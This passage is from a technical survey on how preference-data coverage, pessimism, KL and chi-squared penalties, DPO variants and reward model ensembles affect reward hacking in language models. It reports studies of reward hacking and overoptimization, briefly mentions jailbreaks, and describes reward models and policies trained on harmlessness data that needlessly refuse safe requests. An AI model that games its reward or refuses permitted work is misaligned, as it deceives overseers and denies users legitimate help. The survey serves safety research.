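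The pessimistic version subtracts a penalty proportional to the feature-based concentrability coefficient, measured here from the plain response without an example, times a factor that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 pairs, the coefficient is about 1 for the plain response with an example and about 100 for either flattering response. As $n$ grows, the penalty goes to zero for the plain response with an example, but it doesn't shrink for the flattering ones because their coefficient grows like $\sqrt n$. The comparisons between flattering responses were enough to establish the value of a worked example, so the pessimistic learner chooses the best response, the plain one with an example, even though no labeler ever saw it.

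Every pair in this dataset contains bad behavior, but the ordinary method still fails because the dataset lacks comparisons between responses with the bad trait and responses without it. Counting bad examples in a preference dataset can therefore be misleading.

Zhan and colleagues extend the guarantee from weighted sums to any class of reward functions $\mathcal{G}$. Their method keeps every function in $\mathcal{G}$ that fits the labels nearly as well as the best one. It then picks the policy whose average reward exceeds that of a comparison distribution $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ by the most, judging each policy by the remaining function least favorable to it. In the earlier bomb-making example, labelers saw only a curt and a kind refusal. Some of the remaining functions will give bomb-making instructions a very low score, so the method chooses the kind refusal without an example of the instructions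 in the data.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{tar}}) - J(\hat\pi) \le \sqrt{\frac{c\,C_r^2(\mathcal{G},\pi_{\mathrm{tar}},\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})\;\kappa^2\,\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{n}}.$$

$J$ is the average true reward, $\pi_{\mathrm{tar}}$ is any target policy, $c$ is a constant, and $\mathcal{N}$ measures how many substantially different reward functions $\mathcal{G}$ contains. $C_r$ is the previous section's coefficient for pairs, and the target is the only policy whose coverage it measures. In the three-response example, a guarantee that used the coefficient of "always bad" instead of "always good" would require about 6,700 times as many labels. The coefficient is zero if $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the target, so choosing one of the data's own response distributions as $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ ensures that the learned policy is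 at least as good as that part of the data.

The factor $\kappa$ comes from the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve. When one response is far better, labelers nearly always prefer it, so it is hard to estimate the size of the gap from their labels. $\kappa$ is about 5 for rewards that span 1 point and about 3,000 for rewards that span 8 points. The bound depends on $\kappa^2$, so it is useless in practice when rewards span a wide range, though it is a worst case over all reward functions in the class.

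Zhan and colleagues also prove that a dataset must cover good behavior to some extent for the policy to match it. On the hardest problems in which the best policy's maximum density ratio is at most $C$, every method falls short of the best policy by an amount on the order of the smaller of $C-1$ and $\sqrt{(C-1)/n}$. No similar lower bound can exist for bad behavior under the same assumptions, because the upper bound holds whether or not the data cover bad behavior.

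The same paper has a version without pessimism for comparisons between single actions, which picks the action with the highest estimated reward. To bound this version's coefficient, Zhan and colleagues assume that one of the two actions in each pair comes from a distribution that covers every action. They consider this assumption mild because whoever collects the data decides what to show labelers. It is mild when there are only a few actions, but a developer can't show labelers every possible response to a prompt.

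### Poor responses that look good and good ones that look poor

The problem so far has been a poor response with too high a score, which Rashidinejad and Tian call Type I reward hacking. In their Type II, a good response looks poor because the data contain too few examples of it.

The Type II example starts with a model that is already as good as its policy class allows and a dataset that rarely contains the model's best response. If the only label on that response is unfavorable, training makes the model worse. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss exceeds 0.1 in this example and 0.15 in the Type I example, with the same minimum probability in both. The results cover direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and several related methods.

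DPO includes a KL penalty, and in the Type I example the best policy is not far from the initial one. Rashidinejad and Tian conclude that staying close to the initial model doesn't supply enough pessimism. However, their examples assume that the preference data came from another model. When a developer samples the pairs from the reference policy itself, the policy's most frequent responses will also be common in the data, so the Type II example can't arise in this form.

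The two failures need different repairs because pessimism lowers the estimated reward of any response the data cover poorly, which is right for a poor response but wrong for a good one. Standard guarantees don't help with Type II, because they only ensure that the learned policy does as well as the best policy the data cover. For this failure, Rashidinejad and Tian propose adjusting the labels during training so that unreliable pairs have less and less influence, which preserves more of the initial model's behavior. This is sensible if the initial model was good, but it also preserves any misbehavior that the data barely cover.

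### Two experiments in simulated control

Experiments with simulated robots and similar tasks show both sides of the asymmetry. *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) let agents explore without any reward, relabeled the recordings with a particular task's reward, and then trained policies on them. On this broad data, ordinary algorithms not designed for offline learning matched or beat specialized ones, which is what all-policy coverage should achieve. However, these experiments had a reward function for relabeling, whereas a developer who generates a wide range of chatbot responses still has to get them judged.

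In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested the pessimistic side by replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. In one task, a simulated robot has to hop forward quickly without falling over. Agents trained on these wrong rewards often hopped better than the policy that had collected the data, and in some cases better than agents trained on the true reward.

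This happened because the recordings ended when the robot fell, so the data contained long stretches of staying upright and nothing about what follows a fall. A pessimistic algorithm assigns a low value to behavior outside the data, and here an agent could only stay within the data by staying upright. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm does well if either the rewards are right or the data have this kind of favorable bias.

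The effect was weaker in two settings, as the theory predicts. On more varied datasets from a mixture of policies, agents with wrong rewards generally did worse than agents with the true reward, because there were many ways to stay within the data. In a running task where every recording had the same length, agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation.

In another test, Li and colleagues deleted every step that had incurred a safety cost and ran two of the pessimistic algorithms on the rest. The agents performed about as well as the best specialized safety method for each task, although that method used the full dataset and knew the permitted cost. The agents mostly incurred little cost, except in one group of tasks where other methods also struggled. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary. Deleting the bad behavior made the pessimistic learners safe here, though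 it would leave an ordinary learner with no evidence against that behavior.

Preference datasets don't have this favorable bias by default. Labelers rejected up to half of the responses in them, so a policy can stay well within the data and still behave badly. Separating the rejected responses from the preferred ones requires correct labels. Preference datasets also have no equivalent of the fall that ends a recording. A developer could imitate the deletion by removing harmful responses from the pairs, but the method would then have to be pessimistic enough to steer the policy away from responses missing from the data.

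### What the guarantees assume

Pessimism protects only against errors that the reward class allows for. In the previous section, a reward model with a single feature for sounding confident scored the bad response at 3 after seeing only good and mediocre ones. With 5,000 pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the weight on that feature runs from about 0.91 to 1.09. At the low end, the good response scores 0.91 and the bad one still scores higher, at 2.73. At $\beta = 0.2$, pessimism would reduce the share of bad responses from 84.5 percent to about 69 percent. The data look adequate because, under this model, they leave little uncertainty about the bad response's score. Only a labeled bad response could show that the feature is the wrong one.

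This is probably the best theoretical argument for including bad behavior even when training is pessimistic. The theorems avoid the problem by assuming the reward class contains the true reward. When Zhu and colleagues allow nonlinear reward functions, their error bound keeps a term that doesn't shrink to zero with more data, and they leave open whether one can remove it.

The theorems also assume that labelers err at random, at the rate the Bradley-Terry model predicts. If labelers consistently prefer flattery to an honest answer, more labels on flattery shrink the penalty for uncertainty while the reward estimate stays too high, so better coverage makes a pessimistic learner more likely to choose the flattering response. Leaving flattery out of the data would be safer for such a learner than including it with bad labels.

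Choosing the size of the penalty is also difficult. Jin and colleagues require the penalty to exceed the error on every response simultaneously. The ranking can still be correct when the penalty is quite imprecise. In the table above, any penalty over about 2.2 on the bad response would keep it below the good one. But the penalty helps little if it is small for the responses the reward model misjudges. Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not be directly implementable when the reward model is a neural network, and Zhan and colleagues describe the search over the remaining reward functions as computationally hard in general. Practical methods therefore use approximations that lack the full guarantee.

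For ordinary prompts, the easiest requirement to meet is that the data cover a good policy, because a competent reference policy often gives good answers. Adversarial prompts can break this requirement. If a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training, makes the reference policy comply 9,999 times out of 10,000, the data will contain many harmful answers and hardly any refusals. Pessimism then works against good behavior, because good behavior is rare in the data.

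### What pessimism costs when good behavior is rare

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that pessimistic policies avoid regions where the data are uninformative, even if the true value there might be high. In the three-response example, suppose that the rare response the reward model scored at 3 really is worth 3, so that it is a brilliant answer instead of a terrible one. If it never appears in the data, the dataset and the pessimistic scores are the same in both cases. At $\beta = 0.2$, using the estimates as they stand would give an average true reward of 2.69, while the pessimistic policy gets 0.99. Pessimism lowers the average true reward by 1.7 points if the rare response is brilliant and raises it by about 5 if it is terrible.

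More sampling would eventually correct the mistake. With the same penalty formula, the brilliant response needs about 50 labels before its pessimistic score overtakes that of the good response. At one in 10,000, this takes about 500,000 sampled responses. Other methods might need fewer by luck, but Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that when the best response has probability $1/C_g$ in a dataset of size $N$, and $C_g$ is at least 2, no method can guarantee a loss smaller than the order of $\sqrt{C_g/N}$. When $C_g$ and $N$ are both 10,000, that is on the order of the whole reward range.

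Cruder penalties put rare good responses at a greater disadvantage than necessary. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls penalties based on the full range of rewards overly pessimistic and favors ones that use the variance in the data. These are smaller for responses with consistent rewards, so a moderately rare good response has a better chance of being chosen. They don't help with a response that has no labels, because its variance can't be measured.

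At the other extreme, a heavy enough penalty makes the learner pick the most common response regardless of the reward labels. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that this works very well if the best response makes up more than half of the data. If it makes up 60 percent of 500 samples, the expected loss is below 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the best response makes up less than half, the rule can fail completely. In the three-response example, it would pick the mediocre response. Making the penalties in the table about 24 times as large would have the same effect.

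For a chatbot, the likely result is needless refusal. Suppose a cautious reference policy refuses every question about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and labelers compare one refusal with another. A pessimistic learner will keep refusing, for the same reason it refused to explain bomb-making. Here the bad behavior is refusal, which the data cover thoroughly, but they contain no examples of a helpful answer.

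## Can the training method make up for missing bad examples?

Practical substitutes for the methods in the pessimism theorems either penalize the policy for moving away from the reference policy or lower the score of any response on which several reward models disagree. Both can reduce the need for examples of bad behavior, but they rely on assumptions that often fail when the bad behavior is rare.

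### Why the KL penalty is weak against rare responses

Write $w(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ for the factor by which training has multiplied a response's probability. Under a KL penalty, moving a little more probability onto $y$ costs $\beta(\log w(y) + 1)$ per unit. At the optimum no such move pays, which gives the exponential rule from before:

$$\frac{w(y)}{w(y')} = e^{(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y'))/\beta}.$$

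In the three-response example at $\beta = 0.2$, training multiplied the bad response's probability by 8,450. The logarithm of 8,450 is only 9, so the price of the bad response rose by just 1.8 points. The reward model's mistaken lead of 2 points for the bad response over the good one was enough to pay for that. (The price of the good response fell by the other 0.2.)

A small KL divergence is therefore weak evidence that a policy has stayed within the data. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that a policy with divergence $k$ from the reference policy can still have a density ratio as large as $e^{k/\pi(y)}$ on a response $y$. For example, with a divergence of 0.1, a policy could give a response once in 100 samples when the reference policy gives it once in 2.2 million.

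In Huang and colleagues' four-response example, two rare responses never appear in the data. The most common response has a true reward of 1/2, and the reward model gives one of the rare ones a score of 1 when its true reward is 0. If $\beta$ is at most $1/(2\log n)$, where $n$ is the number of pairs, the KL-regularized policy gives that rare response at least about as often as the most common one, however large $n$ is. For 10,000 pairs, the threshold is 0.054. A $\beta$ of 0.1 would work in this simple case, with a loss of about 0.01, but the paper's appendix gives a more complicated example in which every choice of $\beta$ fails.

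### Why DPO needs more coverage than RLHF

DPO skips the separate reward model and treats $\beta \log w(y)$ as the reward of response $y$. Its loss includes only labeled responses, so it doesn't directly limit the probability of any others.

Song and colleagues show how this goes wrong with three responses, of which the reference policy gives only two. Suppose DPO's implied rewards for those two are both 0.01 too low, which is a very small error. At $\beta = 0.1$ each then gets about 90.5 percent of the probability it should have, and the remaining 9.5 percent goes to the third response. The KL divergence is then infinite, and so is the loss on the regularized objective. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail like this whenever the data don't cover every policy, even if its implied rewards are accurate on average over the data. They also prove that all-policy coverage is sufficient.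 (Language models give every text some probability, so in practice the loss would be very large instead of infinite.)

RLHF samples responses from the current policy during training and applies the KL penalty to them, which requires no new labels. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $2R'/\beta$, so the data only have to cover policies within that distance. Song and colleagues bound the loss by the product of a constant, the largest density ratio among those policies, and the reward model's root-mean-square error on the data.

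This is an advantage over DPO, but the neighborhood can be very large. In the three-response example, the scores go up to 3, so at $\beta = 0.2$ the neighborhood extends to a divergence of 30. The policy that always gives the bad response is only 9.2 away, so the data would have to cover it, and the theorem guarantees no more than the theorem for all-policy coverage. Even at $\beta = 1$, the neighborhood includes policies that give the bad response 70 percent of the time. Song and colleagues conjecture that covering a single good policy is not enough for RLHF with a KL penalty.

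They also propose HyPO, a compromise that adds to DPO a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabeled samples. In a test where a 2.8-billion-parameter model summarized Reddit posts, HyPO raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4 to 50.5 percent and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. The win rate was still below published results for ordinary RLHF.

DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response in a pair. When it does, responses outside the data must gain probability. Song and colleagues give an example where shared features direct that probability to a better response that no labeler saw, but in Huang and colleagues' example it goes to a worthless one. Because falling probabilities for labeled responses accompany both good and bad extrapolation, they are not a reliable warning sign.

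### Penalizing the density ratio itself

Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence,

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(w(y)-1)^2\big] = \tfrac12\,(C^{\pi}-1),$$

where $C^\pi$ is the average density ratio, the concentrability coefficient from the earlier sections. Moving probability onto $y$ now costs $\beta(w(y)-1)$ per unit. For any two responses that the policy still gives, the optimum satisfies

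$$w(y) - w(y') = \frac{\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')}{\beta}.$$

A lead of 2 points at $\beta = 0.2$ now adds 10 to the factor $w$, instead of multiplying it by 22,000 as it did under the KL penalty. The good response's factor is 2.5 and the bad one's is 12.5, so the bad response's probability rises from 0.01 percent to only 0.12 percent.

| β | Bad responses, KL | True reward, KL | Bad responses, chi-squared | True reward, chi-squared |
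|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12% | 0.64 | 0.04% | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 84.5% | −4.07 | 0.12% | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 100% | −5.00 | 2.0% | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −5.00 | 20% | −0.20 |

The two penalties use different scales, so comparing them at equal $\beta$ isn't fair. But the KL penalty does no better than about 0.77 here at any $\beta$, while the chi-squared penalty reaches 0.99 with the same faulty reward model. In general, $w$ can't exceed $1 + R/\beta$ under the chi-squared penalty or $e^{R/\beta}$ under the KL penalty, where $R$ is the range of the scores.

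The penalty also suits the mathematics of reward errors. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on responses from the reference policy. The earlier change-of-measure argument says that its average error under any policy $\pi$ is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$. Splitting the loss into three parts, as in the argument for pessimistic scores, gives

$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{tar}}) - J(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi_{\mathrm{tar}}}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\big(C^{\pi_{\mathrm{tar}}} - C^{\hat\pi}\big) + \varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}.$$

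The trained policy's coefficient $C^{\hat\pi}$ appears with opposite signs in the last two terms, so its total contribution is at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$, however large it is. Setting $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C^{\pi_{\mathrm{tar}}}}$ gives a bound of $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi_{\mathrm{tar}}}}$, which depends only on coverage of the target policy. The same step fails for KL because $C^{\hat\pi}$ can be exponentially larger than the KL divergence. In the three-response example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.08, so the bound guarantees a loss of at most 0.25 relative to "always good". With $\beta$ set this way, to about 0.05, the actual loss is 0.025.

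To avoid training a separate reward model, Huang and colleagues build the penalty into DPO. They change one line of the algorithm, replacing $\log w$ in the loss with $w + \log w$, and also clip extreme values. The logarithm keeps a little KL regularization, which the derivation needs because a pure chi-squared penalty can set some probabilities to zero. They call the method χPO and prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

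$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{tar}}) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi_{\mathrm{tar}}}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $\lesssim$ omits a constant, $V$ limits the range of rewards that a policy can imply, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry labels, pairs sampled from the reference policy, and a set of candidates that contains the ideal regularized policy. It also requires $\beta$ to be tuned to the target's coefficient. If that coefficient is unknown, the bound contains $(C^{\pi_{\mathrm{tar}}})^2$ instead. Like $\kappa^2$ earlier, the factor $e^{2R}$ comes from the Bradley-Terry curve and weakens the bound when rewards span a wide range.

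Their experiments used a model with 1 billion parameters on the same summarization task, with GPT-4o as the judge. These are some of the win rates against a fixed baseline:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the usual settings (first row), the difference is within the noise. χPO is much more robust when the penalty is weak or training goes on too long. The experiments measured summary quality, so they show robustness to overoptimization in general but don't test any particular rare failure.

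The stronger penalty also limits rare good behavior. In the earlier jailbreak example, the reference policy refused only once in 10,000 tries. Suppose the reward model correctly scores refusal 5 points above compliance. At $\beta = 0.2$, a KL penalty would let the policy refuse almost every time, but a chi-squared penalty would hold refusals to about 0.26 percent. A developer who relies on this penalty for safety first has to get the reference policy to refuse reasonably often.

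Huang and colleagues also prove a limit for preferences that don't come from any reward function, for instance when labelers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Data that covers only one good policy is then not enough for any algorithm, however many pairs it includes, because showing that a policy beats the alternatives requires data on them too.

### Guarantees without pessimism

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, seem to contradict all this. They prove that training on the reward estimates as they stand, with an ordinary KL penalty, is efficient when the data cover only the reference policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, coming within $\epsilon$ of the optimum takes at most

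$$n = \frac{6}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta+1}\;\frac{C_0\,\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

pairs, where $\mathcal N$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $C_0$ measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from the reference policy. The count grows like $1/\epsilon$, which is better than the $1/\epsilon^2$ of the other theorems.

Part of the explanation is that Wu and colleagues measure success differently. Their optimum is the policy with the highest reward after subtracting the KL penalty, and that policy stays close to the reference policy. Near this optimum, small changes to the policy barely affect the objective. The loss is therefore at most $1/\beta$ times the reward model's average squared error under an intermediate policy, while the other bounds use the unsquared error.

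When rewards lie between 0 and 1, KL regularization caps density ratios at $e^{1/\beta}$, so data that cover the reference policy also cover every policy that training could produce, up to that factor. The theorem therefore still relies on all-policy coverage, which contributes a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$ to its bound. Including this factor, the constant multiplying $C_0\log(\mathcal N/\delta)/\epsilon$ is about 120 at $\beta = 1$, 1.8 million at $\beta = 0.2$ and 79 billion at $\beta = 0.1$.

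A developer who cares only about reward, without subtracting the penalty, needs a small $\beta$. In the three-response example, the policy "always good" has a KL divergence of 0.92 from the reference policy. To ensure that the penalty lowers reward by no more than 0.05 points relative to that policy, $\beta$ must be about 0.055. The multiplier then exceeds $10^{18}$, even for rewards between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues' bound has no exponential in $1/\beta$, and its factor $e^{2R}$ is only 7.4 for that reward range.

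| Result | What counts as success | What the data must cover | Effect of lowering β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, RLHF | Reward minus KL penalty | All policies near the reference policy | "Near" takes in more policies |
| Huang and colleagues, χPO | Reward alone | One target policy | Less bias, more overoptimization |
| Wu and colleagues, greedy sampling | Reward minus KL penalty | The reference policy | Label count grows exponentially |

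The theorems are therefore compatible. With a strong KL penalty, plain reward estimates are good enough because the policy hardly changes, but they become risky as the penalty weakens. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. Their simulations had only six possible actions and used $\beta = 1$, where the factor is harmless. The simulations also collected labels during training and compared greedy sampling with optimistic methods, which favor uncertain actions, so they don't show that pessimism is unnecessary when the dataset is fixed.

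### When the labeled responses come from other models

Huang and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the reference policy produced the labeled responses. Public datasets often break this assumption. UltraFeedback, for example, contains answers from several models, including GPT-4, whose response probabilities outsiders can't compute. With such datasets, a penalty for moving away from the reference policy doesn't measure how far the trained model has moved from the data.

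In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this case called PEPO. It splits the preference pairs into separate subsets and trains one DPO-style policy on each. After a correction that puts the policies' probabilities on a common scale, the final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of them assigns it, so a response needs support from every policy. PEPO generates text by drawing a response from one policy and accepting it less often when the other policies give it lower probability.

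Barla and colleagues prove that the loss depends only on coverage of the target policy, and PEPO can be used without knowing how the data was produced. However, the proof covers only the tabular case, which treats every response as a separate item with no shared features. The bound grows with the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text. The theorem also requires 24 policies for a single prompt with three possible responses and a 1 percent chance of failure, while the experiments worked best with two or three policies. The proof therefore doesn't directly explain the experimental results.

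Those results are still good. After training on UltraFeedback, PEPO beat the initial Llama model in 76.1 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, against 70.7 percent for χPO. With a Mistral model, the figures were 87.2 and 82.8 percent. DPO's win rate rose for a few passes over the data and then fell sharply, and stopping when its loss on held-out pairs was lowest did not select the best version. Barla and colleagues expect χPO to catch up with PEPO when the reference policy generates the data.

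Mismatched data cause another problem when users disagree about what they want. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (ICLR 2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study distortion, the factor by which the best achievable average utility exceeds what RLHF delivers. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) had found that distortion can grow exponentially with how sharply labels respond to differences in utility. Oko and colleagues trace this exponential growth to the mismatch between the labeled data and the reference policy. For RLHF with clipped rewards, in a representative range of KL penalties, distortion grows only in proportion to that sharpness times a bound on the logarithm of the density ratio between the data and policy distributions. When the two distributions match, distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible.

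These results favor labeling the reference policy's own responses, but adding some deliberately generated failures does little harm to coverage. If 90 percent of the labeled responses still come from the reference policy, each response is at least 0.9 times as likely in the data as under the reference policy. No density ratio then rises by more than about 11 percent, while the ratios for the added failures can fall enormously. If failures replaced the whole dataset, the data might no longer cover good behavior.

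### Using disagreement between reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models, known as an ensemble, and lower the score of any response on which they disagree. Earlier work used three main rules: take the average score, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula,

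$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\beta\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

where the average runs over the ensemble's scores $r$ for the response. The formula is the solution to a game in which an adversary may replace the ensemble's distribution of scores with a worse one, but pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two. A large $\beta$ makes changes too expensive and gives the average score. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the adversary can put all its weight on the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the result is exactly $m - s^2/(2\beta)$.

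Suppose ten reward models agree on the good and mediocre responses in the three-response example, but some of them score the bad response correctly at −5 while the rest score it at 3. At $\beta = 0.2$ the results are:

| Members that score it at −5 | Average score | Bad responses, using the average | Score from the formula | Bad responses, using the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 84.5% | 3.0 | 84.5% |
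| 1 | 2.2 | 9.1% | −4.5 | Almost none |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.2% | −4.7 | Almost none |

The choice of formula makes a large difference when one member dissents, but even the plain average is adequate when two do. If no member dissents, every formula gives the same wrong score.

The variance rule can also lower the score too much. With two dissenting members, it gives a score of about −27, far below any member's own score. The variance estimate is also noisy in small ensembles, with a relative error of about 71 percent for five members, according to Hahami and colleagues. They still recommend the variance rule as the default because small ensembles estimate the finer details of the distribution even less accurately. They stress that the adjusted score is only as informative as the distribution it is computed from.

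### Shared blind spots

Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that reward model ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the members can share the same errors. Hahami and colleagues cite the paper as finding that taking the lowest score can work worse than averaging the scores when an ensemble is too small or its members are too alike.

The reward models in an ensemble tend to make the same errors because they usually start from one pretrained model and learn from the same preference pairs. Some differ only in a small final layer. Labels on relevant comparisons can correct these errors, but without such comparisons, each model extrapolates from similar features and is likely to give a similar score.

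With the earlier reward model that has a single feature for sounding confident, members would barely disagree. If they were fitted to different random samples of 5,000 pairs, they would score the bad response at 3, give or take 0.14. At $\beta = 0.2$, the variance rule would subtract only 0.05, reducing the share of bad responses from 84.5 to about 82 percent. Members that saw the same pairs and differed only in their random starting point would end up with identical weights, so there would be no penalty.

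*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to estimate uncertainty: an ensemble of small final networks, an ensemble of lightweight adapters, randomly switching off parts of one network, and a Bayesian final layer. None was consistently best. The size and prior training of the underlying model mattered most. The methods that leave the pretrained network unchanged did much better when that network had already been trained as a reward model. Gains diminished as models grew, which the paper attributes to larger models being more overconfident.

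The Bayesian final layer did best in most settings, though not on UltraFeedback. It computes uncertainty from the directions in which the features of labeled responses differed, much like the feature-based concentrability coefficient, so it can flag a response whose features are unusual. But a harmful answer whose features look like those of a good one would get low uncertainty, and more pairs of the same kind would lower it further.

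Disagreement between ensemble members can also be meaningless, because two members can agree on every comparison while their scores differ by a constant. *RewardUQ* adds a training term that centers the scores around zero, and warns that studies often overlook this step.

All four methods were reasonably well calibrated on RewardBench, a fixed set of comparisons, meaning their stated probabilities roughly matched how often they were right. *RewardUQ* deliberately leaves out policy training. Average calibration on a benchmark is a poor guide to reliability on responses that training has selected for their high scores, because selection favors cases where every ensemble member is wrong in the same direction.

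Even a few bad examples can be useful if the method takes the lowest score among the ensemble members. In the table above, a low score from one of the ten members was enough to suppress the bad response. When each member is trained on a different subset of the data, as in PEPO, one correctly labeled failure might be enough to produce that low score. But one wrong label could suppress a good response in the same way.

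## Do reward models recognize bad behavior they were never shown?

Reward models often recognize new bad behavior if it resembles something labelers have already compared. They transfer fairly well to new subjects and languages, and labels on one kind of harmful advice change the scores they give to other kinds. But reward models trained only to score helpfulness can rank harmful answers above refusals almost every time.

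The bounds in the earlier sections are worst-case limits on a reward model's error, and the actual error can be smaller. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the root-mean-square error on the labeled data is 0.1, the bound from Tang and colleagues is uninformative once the average density ratio reaches 100. Real training runs far exceed that ratio and still often produce good models. Pretraining is the obvious explanation, since a few labels might be enough to train a language model to score responses using what it already learned about poisons, scams and flattery.

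### New subjects and new languages

*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) tested how well reward models trained on one task judge answers on a different task, using 69 pairs of tasks. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA reward model trained only to judge answers to Python programming problems picked the better answer to US history questions 84 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

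The researchers then built tests to find out what the reward model had learned. After training on ordinary instructions and exam questions, it preferred disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. It also preferred responses that repeated common human misconceptions. Across all the tests, it picked the correct response 66 percent of the time, but its choice matched the response that the original language model rated more probable 70 percent of the time. Larger models did better on unfamiliar subjects but no better on the tests designed to expose mistakes like these.

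The pretrained model could tell good responses from bad ones on the target task, but labels on a different task hadn't led it to do so. When Clymer and colleagues trained it on up to 650 examples of the target task, in some cases after removing misleading cues, accuracy was close to perfect for most tasks.

Later work mostly suggests that reward models can transfer across languages. The clearest evidence is in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024), which used a translated benchmark that included safety. Reward models trained on English preferences scored higher on average than ones trained in the target language. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) reports a similar advantage over a reward model trained on natural multilingual preferences, though its test used only 100 pairs per language. *Aligning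 LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) found smaller gains. Reward models trained on English forum posts were 57 to 68 percent accurate on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations, compared with 51 to 60 percent for the base model.

These results mainly show that a reward model can handle new prompts and wording, since a translated insult is still an insult. Coverage matters more when the comparisons change. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) took fixed features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and fitted a reward to 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, one about safety. Accuracy on UltraFeedback depended on both the size of the learned score gaps and how well the training comparisons connected to the test comparisons. Every reward model used the same pretrained features, so pretraining hadn't removed the need for relevant comparisons.

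### From helpfulness to harm

HH-RLHF comes in two halves, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, which makes it possible to leave out harm altogether. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models on one half, the other half or both. These are average accuracies on pairs from outside the dataset:

| Test | Helpful half only | Harmless half only | Both halves |
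|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse dangerous requests | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Refuse offensive requests | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| Refuse unsafe requests (XSTest) | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| Answer safe requests that look unsafe (XSTest) | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

A reward model that picked at random would score around 50 percent, so a score of 0.2 percent means that the models trained on helpfulness had learned a rule, roughly that answering is better than refusing, and applied it to dangerous requests. The models trained on harmlessness learned the opposite rule and applied it to safe requests. As in the earlier example with a single feature for sounding confident, the training pairs don't separate the intended trait from one that usually accompanies it.

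Training only on harmlessness data unexpectedly helped reward models recognize some misleading answers. On one set of deliberately misleading answers that look helpful, these models were 74 percent accurate, compared with 23 percent for models trained only on helpfulness data.

Tanwar and Atanasova used small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, so a modern reward model might do much better. But the rule about refusing also appears in policy training. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), policies trained with a heavy weight on an HH-RLHF harmlessness reward refused to explain the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model gave those refusals high scores, while a reward model not used in training penalized them. The problem did not arise with BeaverTails, a dataset whose prompts really are harmful. A reward model needs comparisons in which the refusal loses in order to learn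 when refusing is bad.

### From one kind of harm to another

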